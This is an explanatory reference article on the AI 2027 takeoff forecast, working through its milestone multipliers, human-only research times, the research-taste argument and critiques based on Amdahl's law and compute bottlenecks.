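# How the AI 2027 takeoff forecast treats compute limits and research taste

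## What the forecast predicts and how it is calculated

The AI 2027 takeoff forecast is an estimate of how long AI would take to go from fully automating coding to superintelligence, which means far surpassing people at every kind of mental work. This period is called "takeoff". *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) puts its median length at about one year, with very wide margins. Daniel Kokotajlo is a former OpenAI researcher, and Eli Lifland is a forecaster who has also researched the robustness of AI systems. Their forecast accompanies *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a month-by-month story of how superhuman AI might arrive, and sets out the reasoning behind the takeoff, the fastest stretch of that story.

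Kokotajlo and Lifland assume, rather than argue, that a superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, the date in the story, and ask what follows. They also assume no growth in training compute, the computing power that goes into a company's main model. Lifland added in an August 2026 podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, that the company gets no extra chips for experiments either. All progress must therefore come from software, meaning the algorithms and data that turn computing power into capable AI. Kokotajlo and Lifland focus on software because the feedback is quicker. A better algorithm can go into the next model almost at once, while a better chip design takes a long time to reach mass production.

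Hardware still matters because researchers find better algorithms largely by running experiments, which need chips. Experiment compute is the computing power used to test research ideas. A company with a fixed amount of it can make faster progress through better research taste, which is the skill of choosing the right experiments and drawing the right conclusions from them. Taste is measured as progress per unit of experiment compute, so a researcher with five times the taste makes five times as much progress with the same chips.

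### Milestones and multipliers

The forecast has four milestones and starts from the first, the superhuman coder (SC), which does the programming in AI research but doesn't have to decide what to program. With 5% of its compute budget, a company could run 30 of these agents for every human researcher it has, and each agent would finish coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best coder. In the forecast's main case, human scientists still pick the experiments and direct large teams of agents.

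A superhuman AI researcher (SAR) meets the same standards of speed and number for all of a researcher's work, including choosing experiments. Kokotajlo and Lifland expect the leading company in 2027 to own the equivalent of 10 million H100s, a standard Nvidia AI chip. Using 5% of that compute, the company could run a workforce equal to 50,000 of the best researchers, each working at 30 times human speed.

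The superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR) is more skilled, but no faster or more numerous. It exceeds the best human researcher by twice the gap between the best and the median researcher at a leading AI company. The gap is a ratio, so doubling it squares the ratio. If the best researcher is worth five median ones, the SIAR is worth 25 of the best. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) exceeds the best human by twice the gap at every cognitive task, with the gap measured across a whole profession instead of one company's staff.

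Two numbers then describe each step. The human-only time is how long human researchers would need to reach the next milestone without AI help and on fixed hardware. The AI R&D progress multiplier is how many times faster software improves with AI help. If one week with AI brings as much progress as five weeks without it, the multiplier is 5. The multiplier already accounts for time lost waiting for experiments. The human-only time, not the multiplier, accounts for good ideas getting harder to find.

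| Milestone | Median date (80% range) | Multiplier | Human-only years to the next milestone (80% range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SC | March 2027 (assumed) | 5 | 4 (1.5 to 10), but a 15% chance of 0 |
| SAR | July 2027 (March 2027 to March 2028) | 25 | 19 (2.3 to 380) |
| SIAR | November 2027 (May 2027 to 2034) | 250 | 95 (2.4 to 1,000,000) |
| ASI | April 2028 (June 2027 to after 2100) | 2,000 | – |

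At the median estimates, 118 years of human research fit into about 13 months. The story reaches superintelligence slightly earlier than these estimates imply, in December 2027. Kokotajlo and Lifland kept adjusting their estimates after they had settled the plot, and they consider the story's dates nearly as plausible as their medians.

### Where the human-only years come from

The 4 years from SC to SAR are a weighted guess over several cases. Kokotajlo and Lifland give a 15% chance that the gap takes no time because the first superhuman coder is already a superhuman AI researcher, or very close to one. They consider this possible because people are bad at predicting which skills will be hard for machines. They give 25% to a case in which the coder lacks some research skills and needs new training tasks that use no more compute than the old ones. Human engineers would need about 2 years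 to build these tasks. Another 30% goes to a case in which the new training uses substantially more compute. Since the forecast assumes no additional compute, researchers would first have to make training more efficient, which might take 5 years. The last 30% goes to a case in which a scientific idea is missing, such as a way to learn from much less data, and finding it would also take about 5 years.

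For the next gap the authors use a formula. They suppose that human researchers have put in about 10 years' worth of effort, in years at the 2025 pace, by the time AI matches the median researcher at a leading company. They guess that another 5 years would take it from there to SAR. Total effort has then grown from 10 to 15, which is log₂(15/10) ≈ 0.58 doublings. By definition the step from SAR to SIAR is twice as large, and the authors assume that equal gains in skill take equal numbers of doublings. So it needs 1.17 doublings, and total effort must grow by a factor of 1.5² = 2.25:

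15 × 1.5² − 15 = 18.75, or about 19 years.

The result is very sensitive to the guess of 5 years, which has an 80% range of 1 to 25 years. A guess of 1 year makes the next gap 2.3 years, and a guess of 25 years makes it 394 years. Both results are close to the ends of the published range. Kokotajlo and Lifland themselves work through a guess of 10 years, which makes the gap 60 years.

The same case also gives r, the returns to research effort, which is the number of times AI research ability doubles for each doubling of cumulative effort. Kokotajlo and Lifland assume that moving from the median researcher to SAR multiplies progress by about five, roughly in line with their survey of researchers at AI companies. That is log₂ 5 ≈ 2.32 doublings of ability for 0.58 doublings of effort, so r ≈ 2.32/0.58 ≈ 4. The 10-year case gives r ≈ 2.3.

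Once AI does all the research, ability grows as cumulative effort to the power r, and effort accumulates at a speed proportional to ability. If r is above 1, each doubling of ability therefore arrives sooner than the last. An r of 4 is well above 1 and at the high end of rival estimates. It also depends on the fivefold figure. Elsewhere, the forecast uses 3.25 for the gap between median and best researchers, counting taste but not engineering skill. Using 3.25 here would lower r to about 2.9.

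The same procedure gives the 95 years from SIAR to ASI. Lifland guessed that this step is about one and a half times the size of the step from SAR to SIAR. Most of it, a little less than one SAR-to-SIAR step, is reaching two median-to-best gaps above the best human, with the gap now measured across the whole field instead of one company. The rest, about half a SAR-to-SIAR step, is extending this ability from AI research to every other cognitive task. With central values the formula gives about 80 years, and the simulation's median is 95. The upper bound is a million years, which Kokotajlo and Lifland think is probably too high, though they add that software progress on fixed hardware could conceivably stall before ASI.

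### From human-only years to calendar time

Lifland's simplest description of the next step, in the AXRP interview, is to divide the time humans would need by the speed multiplier. Work that would take humans three years takes three-fifths of a year at five times the speed. This works because the multiplier compares AI with humans at the same point in the research, when both have the same ideas left to find.

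In the simulation the multiplier also climbs during each gap, from its value at one milestone to its value at the next. Kokotajlo and Lifland say only that this interpolation is exponential. The formula that follows is this reference's reconstruction, and it assumes that the climb goes with the share of the work already done. If the multiplier rises from a to b, then after a share u of the work it stands at a × (b/a)^u. Each small slice of the human-only time H takes that slice divided by the current multiplier. Adding up the slices gives

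calendar years = (H/a) × (1 − a/b) / ln(b/a).

| Gap | H | Multiplier, a to b | Years if the multiplier stayed at a | Years by the formula | Published median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SC to SAR | 4 | 5 to 25 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.3 |
| SAR to SIAR | 19 | 25 to 250 | 0.76 | 0.30 | 0.3 |
| SIAR to ASI | 95 | 250 to 2,000 | 0.38 | 0.16 | 0.16 |

The formula's results closely match the published figures except in the first row, where the published median is lower because it includes the 15% chance of no gap at all. With that chance included, the formula gives about 0.34. The three medians add up to nine months, less than the 13 months between March 2027 and April 2028. This is normal for estimates with long upper tails, because the median of their sum is larger than the sum of their medians. The tails here are very long, with an 80% range of two weeks to 56 years for the step from SAR to SIAR.

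The takeoff accelerates in this calculation because the multiplier grows faster than the work. Each gap requires about five times as much human-only work as the one before, while the multiplier at the start of the gap rises fivefold and then tenfold. If scarce experiment compute instead held the multiplier at 25 from SAR onwards, the same arithmetic would give 0.76 and 3.8 years for the last two gaps, and about five years for the whole takeoff instead of one.

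Some outside forecasters seem to have disagreed about the multiplier. Kokotajlo and Lifland asked professionals from FutureSearch, a forecasting company, about the first two gaps. For the step from SAR to SIAR, three of them gave a median of 11.5 human-only years, compared with the authors' 19, but a median of one calendar year, about three times the authors' figure. Dividing one median by another is crude, but it suggests an average multiplier of around 12, compared with about 60 from the authors' numbers.

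### Why coding 100 times faster makes research only 5 times faster

Each superhuman coder (SC) is at least 30 times as fast as the best human coder, and there are 30 times as many of them as human researchers. Kokotajlo and Lifland put the combined effect on the coding part of research at about 100 times, but their multiplier for the SC milestone is only 5.

The general reason is Amdahl's law: speeding up part of a process cannot speed up the whole beyond a limit set by the part left unchanged. The computer designer Gene Amdahl made the argument in 1967 about machines with many processors, without writing down an equation. Hill and Marty (2007), in *Amdahl’s Law in the Multicore Era*, give the modern form:

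speedup = 1/((1 − f) + f/s),

where f is the share of the original time that goes to the part that gets faster, and s is how many times faster that part becomes. Suppose coding takes up half of a research project. Making it 100 times faster gives 1/(0.5 + 0.005) ≈ 1.98. Even infinitely fast coding could not push the figure past 2, because the other half of the project, such as waiting for results and deciding what to try next, takes as long as before.

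Kokotajlo and Lifland argue that when coding takes almost no time, a company can do different things with its chips. They get their figure of 5 by estimating five effects of this change, not from this formula. The formula would give 5 only if coding filled about 81% of research time.

The largest is flexible prioritisation, at 1.5 to 3 times. Today a company spreads its chips over several teams, because a single team would leave them idle during the large part of its time it spends writing code. Raising the best team's share of the chips from 20% to 100% might make that team only 1.5 times as fast. Once coding takes almost no time, the team can start each experiment soon after the last one ends, and the same increase might make it about 5 times as fast.

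Smaller experiments contribute a factor of 1.2 to 2, as teams redesign their projects around runs that use little compute or switch to research that needs few chips. Less waste contributes another 1.2 to 2. Agents can look for bugs before a run starts, monitor it and stop it once the answer is clear, whereas at today's companies even medium-sized experiments commonly run overnight with nobody watching. Fancier experiments, which test several variables at once or rule out more confounding factors, contribute 1.1 to 1.5. Lack of diversity contributes a factor of 0.8 to 1, because copies of one system have the same blind spots and cannot ask a colleague who thinks differently.

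Multiplying the five estimates gives 5.8, with a 90% range of 3.4 to 10. The geometric midpoints of the five ranges multiply to almost exactly 5.8. The takeoff forecast then adjusts the figure to 5 after listing reasons it could be higher or lower. It could be higher because a superhuman coder would also help somewhat with choosing experiments and could build better training tasks. It could be lower because the time people spend thinking and planning might become the bottleneck sooner than expected.

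The method may overestimate the multiplier because the five effects overlap. For example, a team that already wastes little compute has less to gain from shrinking its experiments. In a survey for an earlier report, five current and former employees of AI companies considered a similar scenario. Their estimates for the separate effects multiplied to about 14, while their direct estimates of the total averaged about 5. When Kokotajlo and Lifland extended their own list to the next milestone, they got an implausibly high multiplier and set it aside. They call their multiplier of 5 for the SC milestone "just a guess" and had no survey to check it against.

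### What rests on surveys and what on judgement

The researcher multipliers of 25 and 250 have more evidence behind them, mainly small, informal surveys in which AI researchers estimated how much a shortage of compute would slow their work and how much better their best colleagues are than the median ones. The authors supplied several other factors themselves, such as the value of having 30 times as many researchers. The multiplier of 2,000 for ASI is extrapolated from the 250, with a discount the authors chose by judgement.

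The human-only years are based on the authors' guesses, not on a survey. They guessed the 10 years of accumulated effort, the 5 years from median researcher to SAR and the size of the last gap, and the formula gives 19 and 95 years from these inputs. Lifland told AXRP that the inputs were "more rough" than the multipliers and called them the method's biggest weakness, because it is hard to know how to ask anyone about them. Kokotajlo supplied some of the numbers, and Lifland extrapolated from them to the later milestones. Neither had time to estimate every parameter independently, and the result is closer to Kokotajlo's view than to Lifland's.

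The published 80% ranges also leave out an important source of uncertainty, the size of the multipliers. Jurkovic and Lifland acknowledge this in *AI 2027 Timelines and Takeoff Simulations*, the notes to the simulation code. Every run uses 5, 25, 250 and 2,000, so the spread in the dates comes only from the human-only years. The ranges therefore don't account for any doubt that research can go 250 times faster on fixed hardware.

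The starting date is also an assumption, and an early one by the authors' own estimates. In the companion *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), Lifland's median for the arrival of the superhuman coder was 2030, with an 80% range from 2026 to after 2050. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* puts Lifland's April 2025 median for general AI at the level of top human experts at 2031, and Kokotajlo's at 2028. The authors thought 2027 was the most likely year, which is earlier than the median because the forecast has a long upper tail.

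Lifland expects a takeoff that starts later to be slower as well. If automating coding turns out to need little extra compute and few new ideas, the remaining steps probably need little of either. The one-year takeoff assumes that the superhuman coder arrives early, and by Lifland's reasoning, a coder that first appears in the 2030s would probably lead to a slower takeoff.

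## The authors' case that research taste can make up for scarce compute

The multiplier rises from 5 for the superhuman coder (SC) to 2,000 for superintelligence, while the company's stock of chips stays the same. Part of the rise to 25, the multiplier for the superhuman AI researcher (SAR), comes from the AIs being faster and more numerous. Nearly all of the rise after that has to come from research taste, because the AIs at the later milestones are no faster and no more numerous than the SAR.

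### How the authors get to 25

Kokotajlo and Lifland start by imagining a company that replaces every researcher and engineer with a digital copy that finishes tasks 30 times as fast. The chips run no faster, so the copies have only 1/30 as much compute for each hour of thinking. The gain in research speed therefore depends on how much the shortage of compute slows research.

The AI 2027 takeoff forecast cites two informal polls on how compute affects the pace of research. On Twitter, 185 people estimated how much faster their research would go with ten times as much compute, and the median answer was towards the high end of a bracket from 1.2 to 2 times. Six AI safety researchers answered the same question on Slack, with a median of 1.18 times. These six also estimated their pace with 10% of their current compute, and the median was 0.6 times the current pace. Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered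 this to 0.4 for their calculation, guessing that research at the leading companies needs more compute than the respondents' own work.

If every tenfold cut in compute leaves research at 40% of its previous pace, a thirtyfold cut leaves it at 0.4^(log₁₀ 30). The authors give this as 0.22, which makes the company 30 × 0.22 = 6.6 times as fast, or about 7. The correct value is 0.26, which gives about 7.75. This error changes the result much less than the choice of 40% does. The same calculation gives 14 with the Slack poll's median of 60%, and less than 3 with the poll's lowest answer, 20%. Lifland would have preferred about 10 instead of 7 because AIs can work around the clock. Kokotajlo kept 7, partly because the poll had asked only about a tenfold cut.

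Three more changes turn this imaginary company into one staffed by SARs.

| Change | Factor (90% range) | Running total | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone works 30 times as fast | 7 | 7 | Slack poll, adjusted downwards |
| 30 times as many workers | 3 (1.5 to 6) | 21 | Authors' judgement |
| Everyone is as good as the best | 2.5 (1.25 to 5) | 52.5 | Survey of eight researchers and engineers |
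| Copies share the same blind spots | about 0.5 (0.28 to 0.95) | 26 | Authors' "wild" guess |

The extra workers have no extra chips, so they help mostly by getting more out of each experiment. Besides the checking and monitoring that superhuman coders already do, they can think longer about each design and its results, and do theory and other work that needs few experiments.

The factor of 2.5 comes from a survey the authors ran between November 2024 and March 2025. They asked eight friends who worked, or had worked, at OpenAI or Google DeepMind how much faster research would go if everyone at their company were as good as the best person there, compared with everyone being as good as the median. The authors expected an answer of about 4, but the median answer was 6.25. A real company already has some excellent researchers, so they credited the SARs with half of this gain on a multiplicative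 scale, which is √6.25 = 2.5. When they asked about taste alone, without engineering skill, the median answer was 3.25.

The full calculation gives 26, with a 90% range of 8 to 139. Correcting the slip would raise it to about 29.

Kokotajlo and Lifland extended their list for the superhuman coder and got an implausibly high multiplier of 417. The additions included a factor of 2 to 8 for better taste from having more researchers and a factor of 1.5 to 5 for better taste from the researchers being more capable.

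Kokotajlo and Lifland's remaining estimate starts from the interviews with five current and former AI company employees. As Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) describes, the interviewees imagined having 30 copies of each employee, each thinking 30 times as fast, while compute kept growing at its recent rate. Their estimates of the speedup in overall progress ranged from about 1.5 to 20 times and averaged about 5. Kokotajlo and Lifland doubled the average because about half of recent progress has come from training compute, and their multiplier covers only software progress. They then multiplied the result by the same 2.5 for having only the best researchers, and got 24.

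The agreement between 26 and 24 is weaker evidence than it looks, because both estimates include the 2.5 from the same eight people. The interview-based estimate of 24 also leaves out the loss of diversity. The interviewees were imagining copies of a varied staff, but the SARs would mostly be copies of one another. Including the same factor of 0.5 would reduce 24 to about 12.

The interviewees also disagreed about whether the gain would last. One expected three years of progress to take under four months but ten years to take three or four years, so the speedup would fall from 10 times to about 3. Another expected the speedup to grow, with three years of progress taking two years and 30 years taking ten. Most of the five said the main constraint was how long experiments take to run.

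### How taste takes 25 to 2,000

The superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR) is two median-to-best gaps above the SAR. Kokotajlo and Lifland set each gap at 3.25, the survey's figure for taste alone, because they expect engineering to matter little by then. Two gaps multiply progress by about 10 (3.25² ≈ 10.6), which raises the multiplier from 25 to 250. The result depends heavily on this one survey answer. A gap of 6.25 would raise the multiplier to nearly 1,000, while a gap of 2 would raise it only to 100.

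For artificial superintelligence (ASI), the authors estimate a further step 1.25 times as large, which would multiply progress by 10^1.25 ≈ 18. They reduce this to 8 because they expect the returns to research effort to fall, so the multiplier rises from 250 to 2,000. That is 80 times the multiplier for a SAR, an AI that already matches the best human researcher, so an ASI would have to make about 80 times as much progress with the same experiment compute.

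A simulation that Lifland wrote in early 2024 illustrates how taste could make up for scarce compute. His notes, *Pseudocode for the model*, describe a pool of 10,000 possible experiments. They differ in value, meaning how much they would improve the efficiency of AI algorithms, and in how long they take to design, program, run and analyze. A team with taste T draws T experiments at random and runs the one with the most value per unit of researchers' time, so a team with a taste of 1 is picking at random. AI help shortens every stage except running, so better taste is a way to make progress even when experiments take as long to run as before.

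How much this helps depends on how much the experiments differ in value. The simulation draws their values from a lognormal distribution, so most are worth little and a few are worth a great deal. The table gives the typical value of the chosen experiment, as a multiple of the pool's median, for two illustrative spreads that are not Lifland's own. It assumes all experiments take equally long. About one experiment in six is worth at least 2.7 times the median with the narrower spread, and at least 7.4 times with the wider one.

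| Taste T | Narrower spread | Wider spread |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 4.5 | 20 |
| 100 | 12 | 140 |
| 1,000 | 24 | 600 |

Looking at 1,000 candidates instead of 100 only doubles the value of the chosen experiment with the narrower spread, but more than quadruples it with the wider one. T therefore differs from taste in the forecast's sense of progress per unit of compute, and each further tenfold increase in T brings a smaller proportional gain. The pool is also finite, so a team that can already spot the best experiment in it gains nothing from better taste. Lifland did not have time to explore the approach in detail, and the forecast's multipliers don't come from it.

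The people Forethought interviewed disagreed on this point. One thought that the value of experiments probably follows a power law, so there would be a lot to gain from choosing them well. Another thought that noise in the results limits how good anyone can get at choosing experiments, and that many people are already good at it. Two of the five estimated that better-designed experiments would bring gains of around 10% to 15%, and two others estimated gains of 2 to 5 times. But they were imagining AIs of human ability with more time to think, so their answers aren't direct evidence of what superhuman taste could do.

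### The claim of 1,000-fold headroom

Kokotajlo and Lifland believe the best possible AI could be at least 1,000 times better than the top humans at selecting experiments. They see no sharp diminishing returns near the top of the human range, and no reason to think humans are close to the limits of intelligence. Their survey suggests that the best researcher at a leading company has about three times the taste of the median researcher there. They guess that this median researcher has at least three times the taste of the median AI researcher worldwide.

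To estimate how much further research taste could improve, the AI 2027 takeoff forecast borrows Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that something that has lasted a long time will probably last about as long again. By analogy, the authors suggest that the best possible human taste could exceed that of today's best researchers by about as much as theirs exceeds that of their more ordinary peers. A world with a thousand or a million times as many people might then contain someone about 10 times better than anyone alive, which is roughly the level of the SIAR. For improvement beyond that, they rely on the larger variety of possible AI designs, which could differ from the brain in size, structure and methods of learning. They call the argument highly speculative and compare themselves to a caveman wading into the sea and wondering how deep it gets miles from shore.

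The argument is better at showing that some headroom exists than at showing how much. It would be a strange coincidence if the best researcher alive today were also at the limit of what is possible. But the survey measured only the gap between the median researcher and the best, a factor of 3.25. A 1,000-fold improvement would be almost six such gaps above the best human, and even the 80-fold improvement that the forecast uses would be nearly four.

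The one-year takeoff doesn't depend on most of this headroom. If taste stopped improving at the SIAR and the multiplier stayed at 250, the 95 human-only years to ASI would take about 0.38 years instead of 0.16, a delay of less than three months. The first tenfold improvement matters far more, because a multiplier stuck at 25 would stretch the takeoff to about five years. Both figures assume that a limit on taste would leave the number of human-only years unchanged. That assumption favors the forecast, since such a limit might also make ASI harder to reach.

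*You Can't Skip Exploration*, an essay on how research works, distinguishes the number of experiments from the skill of choosing them and the skill of learning general lessons from them. A commenter in the debate over the forecast argued that an AI can acquire better taste only by observing many more experiments, learning more from each one, or reasoning for much longer, and that longer reasoning probably has steeply diminishing returns. Observing more experiments requires more of the scarce compute. The commenter added that old research logs and interviews with researchers might supply some of the missing experience.

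### Amdahl's law and many unlike activities

Some critics told the authors that Amdahl's law rules out such large multipliers. They argued that if AI cannot speed up a task that takes 10% of researchers' time, research as a whole can never go more than 10 times faster.

Kokotajlo and Lifland reply that the argument from Amdahl's law treats research as a fixed list of tasks. Progress is the number of experiments multiplied by the value of each, and the law limits only the number. Suppose that carrying out experiments takes half of researchers' time and AI doesn't speed it up at all. The company can then run at most twice as many experiments. But if AI also chooses experiments that are each worth ten times as much, progress can be up to 20 times as fast.

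In *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, the software engineer Steve Newman (2025) found this reply too simple. He pointed out that AI research also involves collecting and cleaning data, designing tests of new models, managing training runs and evaluating safety, and that progress is not just a product of two factors. Better-chosen experiments don't make up for every delay elsewhere. Choosing experiments well is also an advanced skill, which Newman expected AI to acquire much later than the ability to run them. He described a speedup of 2,000 times as "pricing to perfection", whereas engineers often run into Amdahl's law when they try to make a system just twice as fast.

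In the comments, Newman gave an example with 200 activities, each making up at least 0.1% of the work. AI is vastly better than people at 150 of them and moderately better at 40, but gives little or no help with the last ten. Those ten are at least 1% of the work, so research can go at most 100 times faster.

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, answered that such an AI would not count as a SAR. By definition, a SAR does the whole job better than the best human researchers, including any part that would otherwise be the bottleneck. Even if it were only as good as a person at the last ten activities, it would do them 30 times as fast, so the limit in Newman's example would rise from 100 to 3,000. Greenblatt compared this with pure mathematics, which needs almost no compute. He argued that a billion copies of each of the best mathematicians, all thinking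 1,000 times as fast, would surely make progress more than 1,000 times as fast, however varied their work.

If Greenblatt is right, the objection has to be about something other than automation itself. Humans might need much longer than the forecast's 4 years to build a SAR, or a shortage of compute might hold back even an AI that is better than people at everything. Greenblatt took the shortage seriously, but guessed that better taste and flawless execution could make the same compute more than 100 times as useful. This guess rests on the best employee being about 10 times better than the median one at using compute, a much larger gap than the survey's 3.25 times. Greenblatt still thought the forecast's multipliers were too high and its human-only times somewhat too long, and expected a somewhat slower takeoff overall, with a substantial chance of a much slower one.

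Newman (2025), in *Updates from Comments on AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, largely accepted the answer and withdrew the claim that Amdahl's law would limit progress once each milestone had arrived. Newman had taken "AI researcher" to mean only the work of people with that job title. But the wider definition makes the milestones harder to reach. Greenblatt thinks a SAR would probably have to compete with the best human experts at nearly everything except vision. Newman considered the forecast's range of 1.5 to 10 human-only years unreasonably short for a system that broad. If the step from SC to SAR took 15 human-only years instead of 4, it would last about a year and a half with the forecast's multipliers, longer than the whole median takeoff.

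Lifland expects AIs to acquire the remaining skills fairly quickly after coding. Coding projects that take people months are often vague, and their intermediate steps are hard to check, so an AI that can handle them should already have many of the skills needed for other research. He also sees research taste as a fairly general skill. But he acknowledges that he has not put much effort into defining which activities the milestones cover, and he is inclined to treat data collection separately.

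The argument has a gap, because AI may need new data from people for each advance. If collecting that data takes 0.05% of the original work but stays at human speed, a multiplier of 2,000 falls to about 1,000. Kokotajlo and Lifland expect AI-generated data to ease this problem. Newman still doubted that such large speedups were possible with roughly fixed supplies of compute, real-world data and human experts, but admitted that this might be a failure of intuition.

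### Would a slower company do much worse?

Greenblatt and Lifland's *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* addresses the same doubt by comparing two imagined AI companies. An ordinary company has 4,000 employees and a year to work. A slow company gets the same total compute but has only a week, 800 employees and nobody better than today's median researcher. Greenblatt, the main author, guesses that the ordinary company would match the slow one's progress in a tenth of the time or less.

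An automated company has the same compute as the ordinary one, but it has the equivalent of 50 years to think and 200,000 workers, all as good as the best. Greenblatt and Lifland argue that if losing time, people and talent would slow research at least tenfold, gaining them should speed it up by a similar amount. Greenblatt's best guess is a speedup of about 20 times, close to the forecast's 25 for the SAR.

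This depends on gains and losses being roughly symmetrical, and Greenblatt and Lifland list several reasons why they might not be. Losing the few best researchers could hurt more than having thousands of them would help. A company may also have already balanced its spending on staff and chips, so that more of one without the other adds little. They compare this to growing wheat, where a field with a hundredth of its usual water yields far less, but a hundred times as much water hardly helps. They doubt that AI research is like this, because the compute available for it has grown more than ten-million-fold since 2012 and both people and chips still matter. They concede that it would be hard to be confident either way without experiments that vary the amount and quality of research labour.

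## The case that compute sets a ceiling, and the authors' rebuilt model

Economists have a standard formula for how much extra labour helps when another input stays fixed, and critics of a fast takeoff have applied it to AI research. In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* (2025), Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, sets out their argument and then disputes it.

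### The ceiling and what it would do to the forecast

The constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) formula combines labour L and compute K into a pace of research Y:

Y = (αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ)^(1/ρ).

All three quantities equal 1 today. The weight on compute is α, and ρ measures how easily labour can replace compute. When ρ is zero, the formula becomes K^α × L^(1 − α), so extra labour always speeds up research, though with diminishing returns. When ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks towards zero as labour grows. If compute stays at 1, the pace of research then approaches α^(1/ρ) but cannot exceed it, however much labour is added.

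Davidson weights the two inputs equally, so a ρ of −0.2 puts the ceiling at 0.5^(−5) = 32 times today's pace. The table gives the ceilings for other values of ρ, and the pace the formula predicts when labour is finite.

| ρ | Pace with 1,000 times the labour | Pace with 100,000 times the labour | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 4.9 | 5.5 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 10 | 20 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 18 | 66 | 1,024 |
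| 0 | 32 | 316 | none |

According to Davidson, economists' estimates for other parts of the economy range from −1.2 to −0.15, which would mean ceilings between about 2 and 100. The AI 2027 forecast's multipliers of 5 and 25 are below a ceiling of 32, but its multipliers of 250 and 2,000 exceed it.

This example is this reference's own. Suppose the human-only times stay as they are, and the multiplier reaches 25 at the superhuman AI researcher (SAR), rises to 30 by the next milestone and stays there. The three gaps then take 0.4, 0.7 and 3.2 years, so the takeoff lasts about 4.3 years, compared with 0.9 years without a ceiling. It would last 1.8 years with a ceiling of 100 and about 20 years with a ceiling of 6. A company would buy more chips over periods that long, so a low ceiling would make the takeoff depend on hardware rather than prevent it.

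All of this assumes that better research taste counts as more labour. If it does, an AI with ten times the taste is like a workforce ten times as large, and it faces the same ceiling. But if taste raises the value of each experiment, it multiplies Y from outside the formula, and ten times the taste raises a ceiling of 32 to 320. The forecast's multipliers above 25 depend on this second reading.

We can't tell from the formula which reading is right. A sceptic can accept the second reading and still expect the gains from better research taste to reach a limit. Once AIs get as much as possible from each experiment, the pace of progress stops rising. If ideas also keep getting harder to find, each advance needs more experiments than the last, and progress on fixed compute slows down.

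### Davidson's reasons to expect a high ceiling

Davidson thinks ρ for AI research most likely lies between −0.2 and 0. He distrusts the economists' estimates partly because they come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varies by about a factor of two, whereas a takeoff would change it by several orders of magnitude. The estimates also tend to rise towards zero over longer periods, perhaps because firms need time to reorganise. If a factory doubles its workforce but not its machines, the workers at first get in each other's way. Davidson suggests that fast-thinking AIs could reorganise a research lab in days or weeks. The estimates also describe only the effect of hiring more workers, not of making workers smarter or faster.

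Davidson also argues that researchers need experiments rather than compute itself. An algorithm that is twice as efficient lets a company run twice as many experiments at the same level of capability, so both inputs grow during a takeoff. The obvious objection is that only experiments close in size to the largest models matter, and their number stays fixed. Davidson replies that companies may learn to extrapolate from smaller and smaller runs. He adds that progress in algorithms didn't slow down over the past ten years, even though the number of near-frontier experiments the world could run fell because the largest training runs grew faster than the total supply of compute.

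Davidson gives more weight to two other reasons. First, a ceiling below 10 seems implausible to him after talking with AI researchers about what they could do with unlimited labour, such as shrinking experiments, stopping them early and optimising every layer of the software. Kokotajlo and Lifland used the same kind of judgement for their own multipliers, so this isn't independent support for them. Second, the CES formula assumes that every input is essential, while AI research may offer several routes to the same goal, and compute would have to hold back all of them to limit progress.

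A commenter on Davidson's post pointed out that the formula is symmetrical, so a shortage of labour should also limit the gains from more compute. The compute available for experiments has grown by around eight orders of magnitude in 13 years, while the number of researchers has grown by only three or four. If ρ were strongly negative, labour would have become a hard bottleneck and companies would be spending a shrinking share of their budgets on chips, but they aren't. Davidson found this convincing for raw compute but less so for near-frontier experiments, whose number has not grown nearly as much.

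Davidson concludes that a ρ between −0.2 and 0 would matter little early in a takeoff but a lot once labour has grown 100,000-fold. The difference appears to start earlier in the table, where a ρ of −0.2 already gives a third of the pace of a ρ of 0 with 1,000 times the labour. He tentatively estimates an overall chance of 10% to 40% that software alone could deliver the equivalent of 100,000 times more training compute within a year.

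### Evidence from AI companies' spending

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure the trade-off between compute and staff in AI research itself. They collected 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, and looked at how the ratio of research compute to staff changed as wages rose relative to the price of compute. From this they estimated the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ). Compute sets a ceiling if σ is below 1, but not if it is above 1.

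The two estimates of σ support opposite conclusions. With raw compute as the input, σ was 2.58, so labour could readily replace compute. With the number of near-frontier experiments as the input, σ was −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that extra labour adds nothing without extra experiments.

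The answers differ because the price of compute fell sharply relative to wages, while the cost of a near-frontier experiment rose relative to wages as models grew. Companies bought so much more compute that wages became a smaller share of their research spending, as one would expect if chips can replace people. But they also put a growing share of their money into near-frontier experiments despite the rising cost, as if staff could not replace those experiments.

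If σ is below 1, a software-only explosion can happen in Whitfill and Wu's model only if ideas get easier to find as algorithms improve. They think this is unlikely, because human researchers alone could then produce an explosion. Davidson's argument about efficiency also does not work in the near-frontier version, because a better algorithm improves the experiment and the frontier model in the same proportion, so the number of near-frontier experiments stays the same.

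The data are too weak to choose between the versions. For the second, Whitfill and Wu took a report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024 and applied that ratio to every company and year. This in effect assumes that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed, and they warn that the estimate could be badly wrong as a result. The first version has better data, but its estimate changed when they controlled for training compute, which it should not have done. They also treat all labour as equally skilled, so neither result shows whether the compute ceiling also limits gains from research taste.

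Later theoretical work hasn't filled the gap. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) includes experiment compute as one of several possible bottlenecks. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) leaves experiment compute out of its model, while acknowledging that this bottleneck could prevent an explosion.

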